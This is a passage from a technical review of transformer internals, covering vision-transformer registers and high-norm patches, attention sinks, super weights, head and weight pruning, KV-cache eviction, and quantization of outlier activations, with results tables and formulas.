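The high-norm patches disappeared in all three model families. The table shows the scores without and with registers. The segmentation score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, and the object discovery score is the percentage of images in which LOST correctly located an object.

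| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

The large gains from registers are in object discovery, and even there DINOv2 stayed below the original DINO, which scored 61.9. OpenCLIP got slightly worse. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on OpenCLIP's attention values, and the model's value matrices already filter out the high-norm patches. Value matrices in many language models filter out sink tokens in the same way.

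The registers took over the role of the high-norm patches. A probe identified the type of aircraft 73.3% of the time from a high-norm patch in a DINOv2 model without registers, and 71.1% of the time from the register in a model with one. Probes on ordinary patches had about the same accuracy in both models (15.5% and 14.5%). One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the attention maps, though ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers.

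*DINOv3* (2025) reports that high-norm patches also appear in a model with 7 billion parameters, and that four registers again removed them. In a comparison after 150,000 training steps, registers raised ImageNet accuracy from 86.4% to 86.6% and lowered the segmentation score from 53.2 to 53.0. Registers therefore cleaned up the features at this size without clearly improving the scores. The alternative of giving each attention head a learned extra key and value left some high-norm patches and scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 52.7 on segmentation.

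Registers did not remove the model's outlier features, which appeared at every patch of every image. Deleting the outlier channels from the finished model changed little, so it can do without them. Penalizing them during training made the model worse, although the penalty may also have disturbed training in other ways.

### Moving the high-norm patches without retraining

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. Jiang and colleagues found a way to add a register to a trained model by changing a few activations while it runs.

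Jiang and colleagues first traced where the large norms come from. High-norm patches appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6 in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and of layer 17 in the large DINOv2. In OpenCLIP's layer 6, fewer than 10 hidden units were consistently very active at these patches. They call such units register neurons. These neurons' output weights are unusually large in a few channels, much like those of the hidden units behind massive activations in language models.

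The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2).
2. Average each hidden unit's activation over the marked patches, in the layers up to the point where high norms appear.
3. Select the units with the highest averages, 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2.
4. Add one token of zeros to the input. While the model runs, move each selected unit's largest activation to that token and set the unit to zero everywhere else.

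If $a_n(p)$ is the activation of unit $n$ at token $p$, and $r$ is the added token, the last step replaces it with

$$a'_n(p) = \begin{cases}\max_q a_n(q) & \text{if } p = r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose a register neuron has activations of 0, 9, 0 and 7 at four patches. After the edit, it has 0 at all four patches and 9 at the added token. The feed-forward block then produces the high norm at the added token, and the attention that went to the two background patches goes there too.

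The choice of neurons matters. When Jiang and colleagues edited the same number of random neurons instead of the register neurons, the high norms did not move, even when they gave the random neurons the register neurons' activations.

In DINOv2, this test-time register worked almost as well as trained ones. The object discovery score rose from 32.2 to 53.8, compared with 56.2 for a model trained with registers. Segmentation rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. OpenCLIP again gained almost nothing in object discovery (30.8 to 30.9). Its attention maps did separate objects from the background better, and the average overlap rose from 34.7 to 40.0, but the share of correctly classified pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%.

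When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons in OpenCLIP to zero, ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. When they instead moved the neurons' high-norm activity to an extra token, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The model therefore depends on this activity, but the activity does not have to be in the image patches.

The function does not even need a token. Jiang and colleagues recorded the register's key and value in every attention head, averaged them over 1,000 images and added the averages to each head as a fixed key $k'$ and value $v'$:

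$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j + a_{i}'\,v', \qquad a_i' = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\exp(q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}) + \sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}$$

Here the weights $a_{ij}$ and $a_i'$ share a denominator, so together they still add up to one. With the register neurons set to zero and these constants in place, accuracy returned to 71.3% and no high-norm tokens remained in any layer.

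Relocating high norms can also erase part of an image. A typographic attack places a misleading word on an object so that the model names the word instead of the object. Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches that contained the word, which cut the attack's success rate against OpenAI's CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text worked equally well (7.6%). This is direct evidence that a patch loses its content when its norm becomes high. The same edit could presumably hide a road sign too.

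Sinks can be moved in language models too. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that rotating an ordinary token's hidden state towards that of BOS created a sink and massive activations at that token, and that rotating a sink token's state towards that of an ordinary token removed both.

### Whether the model uses what registers store

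Linear probes can show that a token contains information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Register tokens do contain information about the image. In the large DINOv2 model, a probe on the test-time register reached 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image and 85.6% for the class token. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) uses a test-time register from a frozen vision model to guide an image generator.

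Replacement experiments suggest that the vision model itself makes little use of this information. The fixed key and value in OpenCLIP were the same for every image, and accuracy was unchanged. Sun and colleagues (2024) had earlier set all four trained registers in DINOv2 to their averages in every layer, and ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of four model sizes.

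Classification may be too easy a test, since the class token can gather its own summary of the image. Fesser and colleagues therefore measured changes in the final patch vectors. They found two kinds of sink in the largest DINOv2. In the early and middle layers, most sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens, and setting these vectors to zero changed the final patches little. In deeper layers, sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token, so zeroing them changed the final patches substantially.

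The second kind seems to distribute stored information, and most of what it distributes is the same for every image. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a sink's value with the sink value from a different image, the final patches changed much less than when they inserted an ordinary patch's value. Both kinds also appeared in the version of DINOv2 trained with registers, mostly on the registers.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, report a result that is harder to reconcile with constant registers. In the small DINOv2, replacing one register with its mean lowered the cosine similarity of the model's representations by about 0.01, but replacing a second lowered it to about 0.50. When Sun and colleagues replaced all four in a model of the same size, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The different measures may explain the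 discrepancy, because a representation can change a lot and still support the same classification.

Varma and colleagues also broke the register vectors down into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs an activation from a few active features. Switching off the five most active features lowered similarity by 48%, about the same as the 47% drop from switching off the five least active. If the model relied on particular stored content, the choice of features should have mattered more. The reconstructions were also poor, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the originals, so much of the damage may have come from the reconstruction itself. Their comparison with high-norm patches is even weaker, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found no such patches in a DINOv2 model of this size.

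### Sinks in language models and combined models

Vision registers store information about the image, whereas a language model's first token cannot store anything about the text that follows it. But in both cases, constants can replace most of what the trained network depends on.

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens and, like vision transformers, can attend in both directions. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), their sinks move during generation and often fall on mask tokens or white space, much as vision sinks fall on empty background. Replacing the moving sink with one fixed sink token, which closely resembles a register, consistently improved performance. Su and colleagues report that removing the sinks from such models causes only minor damage, so two-way attention does not by itself make a sink important.

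Some sinks in text do contribute content. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines image generators that use a language model to process the prompt. The fixed formatting tokens around the prompt act as the main sinks, but they also help determine what the image shows.

Models that answer questions about images combine a vision transformer with a language model, and either part can produce sinks. Jiang and colleagues found that high-norm patches in the vision transformer of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B also drew the language model's attention. A test-time register removed these spots and left the average score on eight benchmarks at 46.2. But *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) finds that the language model largely determines whether image tokens become sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision transformer, but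 InternVL3.5-8B has a newer language model. Sinks receive 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. Adding registers to the vision transformer would probably not remove sinks that depend on the language model.

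## Pruning weights, attention heads and cached tokens

Pruning saves memory and computation by deleting parts of a trained model. The simplest rules delete the smallest weights, the attention heads that look idle and the oldest cached tokens. Outlier features, super weights and attention sinks can make all of these rules fail.

### Small weights on large channels

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. It worked well on earlier, smaller networks but badly damages large language models, even when it removes a modest share of the weights. Sun and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to outlier features, whose values in large models are about 100 times the typical size.

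A weight affects the output only through the input it multiplies. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight from input channel $j$ to output $i$, and let $X_{tj}$ be the value of channel $j$ at token $t$. Deleting the weight changes output $i$ at that token by $W_{ij}X_{tj}$. Over a sample of text, the total size of the change is

$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_t (W_{ij}X_{tj})^2} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the norm of channel $j$ over all tokens in the sample. This is the score that Wanda, the pruning method of Sun and colleagues, uses to rank weights.

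For example, suppose one weight is 0.01 and its channel has a norm of 100, while another is 0.5 and its channel has a norm of 1. Their scores are 1 and 0.5. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight because it is 50 times smaller, although deleting it changes the output twice as much. If both channels had the same norm, the two rules would agree.

The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks after each method deleted half of the weights. SparseGPT, an earlier method, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones.

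| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 59.7% | 51.1% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 67.3% |

Part of Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning may come from ranking weights separately for each output and removing the same share from each group. Sun and colleagues found that this grouping also improves magnitude pruning in language models, but not in image classifiers.

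SparseGPT's score is closely related to Wanda's:

$$S^{\text{GPT}}_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}^2}{\big[(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. If $\lambda$ is zero and $X^\top X$ is diagonal, this is exactly the square of Wanda's score. The off-diagonal entries measure which channels vary together. If two channels always have the same value, SparseGPT can delete the weight on one and add it to the weight on the other without changing the output. Wanda doesn't use these entries, yet it does about as well in the table, so the size of the inputs seems to matter most.

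Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning is less consistent in newer, smaller models. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, deleted half the weights of Llama 3.2 1B. Perplexity rose from 17.7 to 2,583 with magnitude pruning and to 53.1 with Wanda. They write that Wanda did better in every model, but in Gemma 3 1B it did worse when they deleted 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights. At 20%, perplexity was 286 with Wanda and 93.8 with magnitude pruning. The unpruned Gemma already had a perplexity of 64.2, which is high for a modern model, so the way they measured perplexity may have distorted the comparison.

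Wanda should also keep super weights. A weight's score is at least its contribution to the output at any single token, and a super weight's contribution at a spike token makes up most of a massive activation. Since the first token of nearly every text is a spike token, even a small sample gives the super weight a very high score. Magnitude pruning usually keeps super weights too, because they are fairly large, so the damage it does probably comes from deleting many small weights on outlier channels.

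### Deleting super weights

When Yu and colleagues set the super weight of Llama-7B to zero, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70% to 35%. In a second test, they kept the super weight and deleted the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes, some of which were larger than the super weight. Perplexity rose only to 6.08, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

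Without its super weight, the model assigns higher probabilities to common words with little meaning. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the weight was deleted, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

Oh and colleagues deleted the weights that feed the massive activation instead. They chose the five hidden units with the largest values in the layer where that activation forms, and set those units' rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ to zero. In Llama-3-8B, these rows contain 40,960 weights, about 0.0005% of the model. They also ran the opposite test, keeping only those rows and setting the rest of the two matrices to zero. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tasks.

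| Model | Unchanged | Five units deleted | Only five units kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75, 73.0% | 104.57, 39.4% | 10.15, 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.68, 80.1% | 11,136, 38.9% | 3.47, 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.41, 81.3% | 1,786, 38.1% | 2.47, 76.4% |

Deleting five units did far more damage than deleting all the others in the layer. Oh and colleagues conclude that pre-training concentrates on these weights. A simpler explanation is that a model with dozens of layers can lose most of what one feed-forward block computes, but nearly all its later layers depend on the spike those five units produce.

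Other models were less fragile. When Oh and colleagues deleted 50 units in the Mixtral-8x7B expert that handles the BOS token, the model's accuracy fell considerably, but it did not break down completely.

### Whether a super weight can be found by its size

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026) repeated the deletion in ten models. For five of them, it reports using the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed.

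| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinity | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinity | 80.8% → 25.1% |

ARC-Easy consists of school science questions with four possible answers, and the answer with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% correctly even though its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss most of the damage to a model's ability to write.

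The replication had no published coordinates for the other five models, so it deleted the two weights with the largest magnitudes. This had no measurable effect on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-1.5B or three Llama models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B). These models may have no super weights, or their super weights may not be the largest ones.

The original experiment on Llama-7B shows how a search by size can fail. Some of the model's weights are larger than its super weight, but deleting them does little harm. Someone who tested only the largest weights could have concluded that Llama-7B has no super weight either.

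The Llama results also suggest that size is the problem. Llama-3-8B collapsed after losing its largest weights, while its close relative Llama-3.1-8B was unaffected. Yet a model derived from Llama 3.1 8B forms its spike in the same layer and the same two hidden units as Llama 3 8B. In Llama-3.2-1B, Mao and colleagues found that the largest activations jump sharply once, at the second block, and then barely change until the late blocks. This model clearly has weights that create massive activations, but nobody has shown that deleting a single one would ruin it.

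Gemma-2-9B is the best candidate for a model without super weights. Owen and colleagues set its massive activations to zero with little harm. If the model barely depends on these activations, no single weight can be critical just for producing them.

It is unclear how the replication chose the weights in the models that collapsed. According to one passage, it picked the OLMo weights by size, but according to others, it used the coordinates from Yu and colleagues. If selecting by size did find the right weights in OLMo, the method works in some models but not others. Yu and colleagues' published list also has no entry for Llama-3-8B.

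Searching by activation is more reliable but can also produce false candidates. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) looked for super weights in four mixture-of-experts models by recording where the input and output of $W_{\text{down}}$ both exceed 50. Every model had candidates, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel deleted them. Its super weights lie in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified by deleting whole experts. Some activation spikes appeared with one prompt but disappeared in the average over 100 varied prompts.

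Wesel suggests that most of these models lack super weights because training spreads the work evenly across experts, and that Qwen3-MoE differs because it balances the load over larger batches of text. Testing this would require expensive training runs.

A search therefore needs a second step that deletes each candidate and measures the result. Qin et al. (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, rank neurons, mask them one after another and watch for a sudden rise in perplexity. Masking three to ten neurons was enough to destroy a model's language ability, and almost all of these neurons were in $W_{\text{down}}$.

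Gradients offer another way to find critical weights. If a weight $\theta_i$ changes by a small fraction $\epsilon$ of its value, the loss $\ell$ changes by about $\epsilon\,\theta_i\,\partial\ell/\partial\theta_i$. Deleting the weight means setting $\epsilon = -1$, so the estimated increase in loss is

$$\ell(\theta_i = 0) - \ell(\theta) \approx -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_i}$$

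*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) ranked weights by this quantity. In Llama-3.2-3B, deleting about 1,500 of the top-ranked weights brought scores on most tests close to zero. Deleting the same number of weights chosen by size did much less damage.

However, the estimate is unreliable for a change as large as deleting a weight. Datta and colleagues also deleted the weights with the most negative scores, which should have lowered the loss, but the model collapsed just as quickly. Most of the weights they found are in the last layers, whereas super weights are usually in early ones. Their result confirms that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance in Llama-3.2-3B, but it does not show whether the model has a super weight.

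### Heads that look idle

A head that gives nearly all its attention to a sink usually adds little to the residual stream, so it is an obvious candidate for pruning. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models. They selected the heads separately for each input, set those heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

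When heads were chosen by their attention to the first token, an average of 4.6% could be switched off while accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. Using the best of the other 11 measures for each model raised this to 12.2%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because each model's best measure was chosen on the same exam used to test it.

The best measure in most models was the size of the head's output. If $o_t^h$ is the output of head $h$ at token $t$, and a layer has $n$ heads, the score is

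$$\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert o_t^h\rVert}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h'}\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert o_t^{h'}\rVert}$$

A head with a score of 0.1 produces outputs a tenth as large as the average head in its layer.

Attention to the sink is a weaker sign that a head contributes little, because it ignores the value vectors. Suppose one head gives 95% of its attention to a sink whose value vector is zero, and the average value vector of the other tokens has a length of 40. The head's output has a length of 0.05 × 40 = 2. Another head gives such a sink only 30%, but the average value vector of its other tokens has a length of 0.5, so its output has a length of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The second head contributes less, although it gives more attention to tokens other than the sink.

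The difference between the two measures was largest in the OLMo-2 models. In the version trained on human preferences, attention to the first token identified 2.1% of heads as removable, and output size 20.6%. To mark 15% of heads as inactive in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the attention threshold at 7.7% on MMLU but at 26.5% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Both thresholds are below the 30% that Gu and colleagues require of a sink, so many of the marked heads were probably not sink heads. The marked heads were also in late layers on MMLU but in early layers on PIQA. With output size, the threshold and the layers were much the same on both tests.

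Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose heads separately for each input, so their 12.2% is not the share of heads that an engineer could delete permanently. A head that is idle on one input may be needed on another. Guo and colleagues, in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that head 26 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but becomes active on code from GitHub. Deleting this head because it was idle on prose would damage the model's work on code.

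Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, permanently deleted heads. They ranked heads by their average attention to BOS on MMLU questions and set the output weights of the highest-ranked ones to zero. They did not prune the first and last layers. In the table, multiple-choice accuracy is an average over eight tests, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that the model solves in writing.

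| Model | Heads deleted | Multiple-choice accuracy | Perplexity | GSM8K with 12.5% of heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.21 → 11.27 | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.18 → 13.61 | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.71 → 20.55 | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.31 → 19.87 | 86.1% → 31.7% |

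Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, but its score on written maths fell by almost two thirds, and its score on programming problems fell from 75.0% to 54.3%. Other pruning rules did even worse. The model scored only 18.8% on GSM8K after pruning with an adapted version of Wanda.

One possible reason is that some heads are idle on MMLU questions but active when the model works through a calculation. Another is that small errors add up over a long answer. If each of 100 tokens had a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, only 37% of answers would avoid one. Qwen3-4B happens to have kept the same share of its GSM8K score. Ranking the heads by their attention on maths problems instead of MMLU questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

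Deleting many sink heads at once may also remove a combined output that tests on single heads miss. Sok and colleagues found that deleting any one strong sink head barely affected MMLU accuracy. But a sink's value vector is not always zero, and small constant outputs from hundreds of heads could add up. Replacing each deleted head with its average output would preserve that constant part, but Sok and colleagues did not do this.

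The same ranking worked poorly for choosing which whole layers to delete from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a quarter of the layers raised perplexity above 1,000 under every rule tested, and the paper's own rule cut multiple-choice accuracy from 67.3% to 39.0%. The paper also notes that the ranking may be useless in models with a learned sink parameter, where leftover attention need not go to BOS. It did not measure social bias or toxicity in the pruned models, and advises testing for harmful discrimination before deploying one.

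Deleting a sink head is much safer than deleting the sink. The head adds almost nothing, so removing it changes little. Deleting the sink leaves the head in the model, where it has to spread its attention over irrelevant tokens.

### Evicting tokens from the cache

A language model generates one token at a time and keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and the simplest way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. Once the text outgrows the cache, this rule evicts the first token and the attention sink with it.

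Xiao and colleagues tested whether models need the first tokens for their content or for their position. Llama-2-13B's perplexity rises sharply when the first four tokens leave the cache. Replacing those tokens with four line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, close to the 5.40 with the original tokens. The content therefore hardly matters, which fits the later finding that almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first in a Llama 2 model.

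The number of first tokens a model needs varies, as these perplexities on long books show:

| Model | None kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping the first four tokens in the cache, but of the models they tested, only Llama-2-7B benefited from keeping more than one. They suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training sequences do not all begin with the same token. Llama 2's developers added the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before cutting the text into training sequences, so most sequences began with a random token.

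The oldest token left in the cache cannot just become the sink. The model computed its key and value when other tokens preceded it, so it probably has no spike. If the model recomputes everything in the window for each new token, the oldest token is processed as a first token and can spike. Recomputation keeps perplexity low but is slow. Xiao and colleagues' method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens along with the most recent ones and runs up to 22 times faster than recomputation.

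StreamingLLM also renumbers the cached tokens. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, they get positions 0 to 6, and the next token gets position 7 instead of 9. Without this step, the distance to the first tokens would grow beyond any the model was trained on.

With these changes, Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia models processed texts of up to four million tokens with stable perplexity. This does not mean that they remembered those texts, because a model can predict the next word well from the last thousand tokens and still be unable to answer a question about anything it has evicted.

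Xiao and colleagues also trained small models, with 160 million parameters, to test whether a dedicated sink would help. One model had the same learned token at the start of every training text. Its perplexity was 18.01 when that was the only initial token kept in the cache, while an ordinary model needed two initial tokens to reach 18.05. When they evicted all the initial tokens, perplexity rose to 1,235 in the model with the dedicated sink but only to 27.87 in the ordinary one. Training with a dedicated sink made the model easier to run with a small cache but much more dependent on that one token.

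A third model used Miller's proposed softmax, which adds one to the denominator, but it still depended on its first token. Its perplexity rose to 29,214 when the cache kept none of the first tokens, compared with 19.90 when it kept one.

Cache compression now usually accounts for sinks. Su and colleagues, who surveyed more than 210 studies, describe deliberately keeping sink tokens as a common strategy in both cache compression and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others.

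Engineers still have to know where the sink is. In Mistral-7B without a BOS token, the massive activation appears at the first full stop instead of the first word. If that full stop is the tenth token, a rule that keeps only the first four tokens will evict it. Rules that score tokens by their contribution to a head's output could also evict a sink, because a sink with a value vector of zero contributes nothing and would rank last.

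## Quantization and numerical range

Quantization stores each of a model's numbers less precisely, whereas pruning deletes some of them. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory a model needs, and many chips multiply 8-bit numbers faster. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the largest values, because they determine how finely all the others are rounded.

### Rounding with a shared scale

The most common method, absolute-maximum rounding, maps a group of numbers $X$ onto the integers from −127 to 127:

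$$s = \frac{\max|X|}{127}, \qquad \hat X = \mathrm{round}\Big(\frac{X}{s}\Big)$$

Multiplying $\hat X$ by the step $s$ recovers the original numbers approximately.

Suppose the largest value in a group is 60. The step is then 60/127, or about 0.47, and every value with magnitude below about 0.24 rounds to zero. If all the other values lie between −1 and 1, they round to just five grid points (−0.94, −0.47, 0, 0.47 and 0.94). Without the 60, they could use all 255. With 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, so the step is about 8.6 and every value with magnitude below about 4.3 rounds to zero.

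It therefore matters which numbers share a scale. A linear layer with weights $W_{ij}$ computes $Y_{ti} = \sum_j X_{tj}W_{ij}$ for token $t$ and output $i$. If each token has its own scale $a_t$ and each output its own scale $b_i$, both factor out of the sum:

$$Y_{ti} \approx a_t\, b_i \sum_j \hat X_{tj}\hat W_{ij}$$

The chip can add up integers and rescale once at the end, but not if each input channel $j$ has its own scale, because that scale would have to be applied inside the sum.

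Outlier features and massive activations cause different problems for quantization. An outlier feature is large at many tokens, so it coarsens the quantization grid for most of them even if each token has its own scale. A massive activation coarsens the grid only for its own token when each token has its own scale, but for every token when they all share one.

Engineers also choose when to set the scale. Dynamic quantization sets it while the model runs, based on the largest value measured. Static quantization sets it in advance using sample texts, called a calibration set. Static quantization is faster, but the same range has to suit every future input.

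### LLM.int8() and the outlier channels

Dettmers and colleagues showed in 2022 how outlier features made 8-bit rounding fail in larger models. The table gives perplexity on web text.

| Parameters | 32-bit | 8-bit, one scale per matrix | 8-bit, scales per token and output | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
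| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

With ordinary 8-bit rounding, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter one. The smallest model also degraded badly, although it had only one outlier feature, so the spread of outliers does not explain every drop in performance.

In small models, outlier features appeared in some layers and on some inputs. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rose from 35% to 75%. But the 6-billion model was EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7-billion model came from Meta, so differences in training may explain part of the jump. The increase was gradual when Dettmers and colleagues ordered the models by perplexity instead of size.

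Setting the outlier channels (at most seven per model) to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000% and reduced the average largest attention weight from about 40% to 20%. Zeroing seven random channels raised perplexity by about 0.1%.

The remedy was to leave these channels in 16 bits. If $O$ is the set of channels containing a value of at least 6, LLM.int8() computes

$$Y_{ti} \approx \sum_{j\in O} X_{tj}W_{ij} \;+\; a_t\, b_i\sum_{j\notin O}\hat X_{tj}\hat W_{ij}$$

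The first sum covers only about 0.1% of the channels, so the memory needed for the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM still fell by a factor of 1.96. The remaining drawback is that splitting the multiplication takes extra time, which could make models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters run slower than in 16 bits.

### Moving the scale into the weights

SmoothQuant, also from 2022, avoids the split by shrinking each outlier channel and enlarging the weights that read it:

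$$X_{tj}W_{ij} = \frac{X_{tj}}{c_j}\,\big(c_j W_{ij}\big)$$

With $c_j = 20$, division reduces an activation of 60 to 3, and multiplication raises a weight of 0.02 to 0.4. Engineers can build the division into the learned scales of the preceding normalization step, so it adds no computation while the model runs.

Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, tested SmoothQuant with 8-bit weights and activations on six models. Calibrating it with the same sentences in different languages made no measurable difference to accuracy, even for OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model that was very sensitive to the calibration language under two methods with 4-bit weights.

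SmoothQuant helps little with massive activations because it divides each channel by the same factor for all tokens. If a channel holds 2,500 at the first token and 1 everywhere else, dividing by 50 gives 50 and 0.02, which is still a ratio of 2,500 to 1. Larger factors also make the weights harder to round, which matters more at 4 bits than at 8.

### Rotating the basis

A rotation mixes the channels so that an outlier in one of them spreads over all. If $H$ is an orthogonal matrix, then $HH^\top = I$, and rotating both the activations and the weights leaves the result unchanged:

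$$(XH)(WH)^\top = X\,HH^\top W^\top = XW^\top$$

Methods of this kind usually use a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of channels. With four channels, it can turn the vector (60, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2) into (30.2, 29.6, 30.2, 30.0), which roughly halves the largest value and the quantization step. With 4,096 channels, a single value of 60 would contribute only about 0.94 in magnitude to each channel.

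Rotation works because Adam tends to put extreme values in single channels, and the architecture does not require this. Engineers can merge most of the rotations into the weights before the model runs. The rotations just before $W_{\text{down}}$ and after rotary position embedding have to be applied while it runs.

*PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well rotation works when activations are quantized to 4 bits. The input to $W_{\text{down}}$ in the second layer of Llama 2 7B contained values above 1,500. After a Hadamard rotation, the largest was about 15, roughly the value expected from spreading 1,500 over 11,008 hidden units ($1500/\sqrt{11008} \approx 14$). The mean squared error in the layer's output fell from 54.63 to 7.88.

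A rotation does not change the length of a token's vector, so a spike token stays much larger than its neighbours. Before rotation, the largest value at a spike token was up to 4,161 times that of the median token, and afterwards it was still 461 times that value. Quantizing Llama-3-70B's weights, activations and cache to 4 bits with the rotation method QuaRot raised perplexity from 2.85 to 6.82.

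### Keeping sinks exact or computing them in advance

Sink tokens also affect the quantization of cached keys and values, but for a different reason. *KVSink* (Su and Yuan, 2025) found that the keys of sink tokens in Llama 2 7B are unusually small, like their values.

Unusually small values can also make a quantization grid coarser. Suppose a channel of the keys lies between 9 and 11 at ordinary tokens. A grid fitted to that range covers a width of 2. If it also has to include a sink's key near 0, it covers a width of about 11, and the step is about 5.5 times larger.

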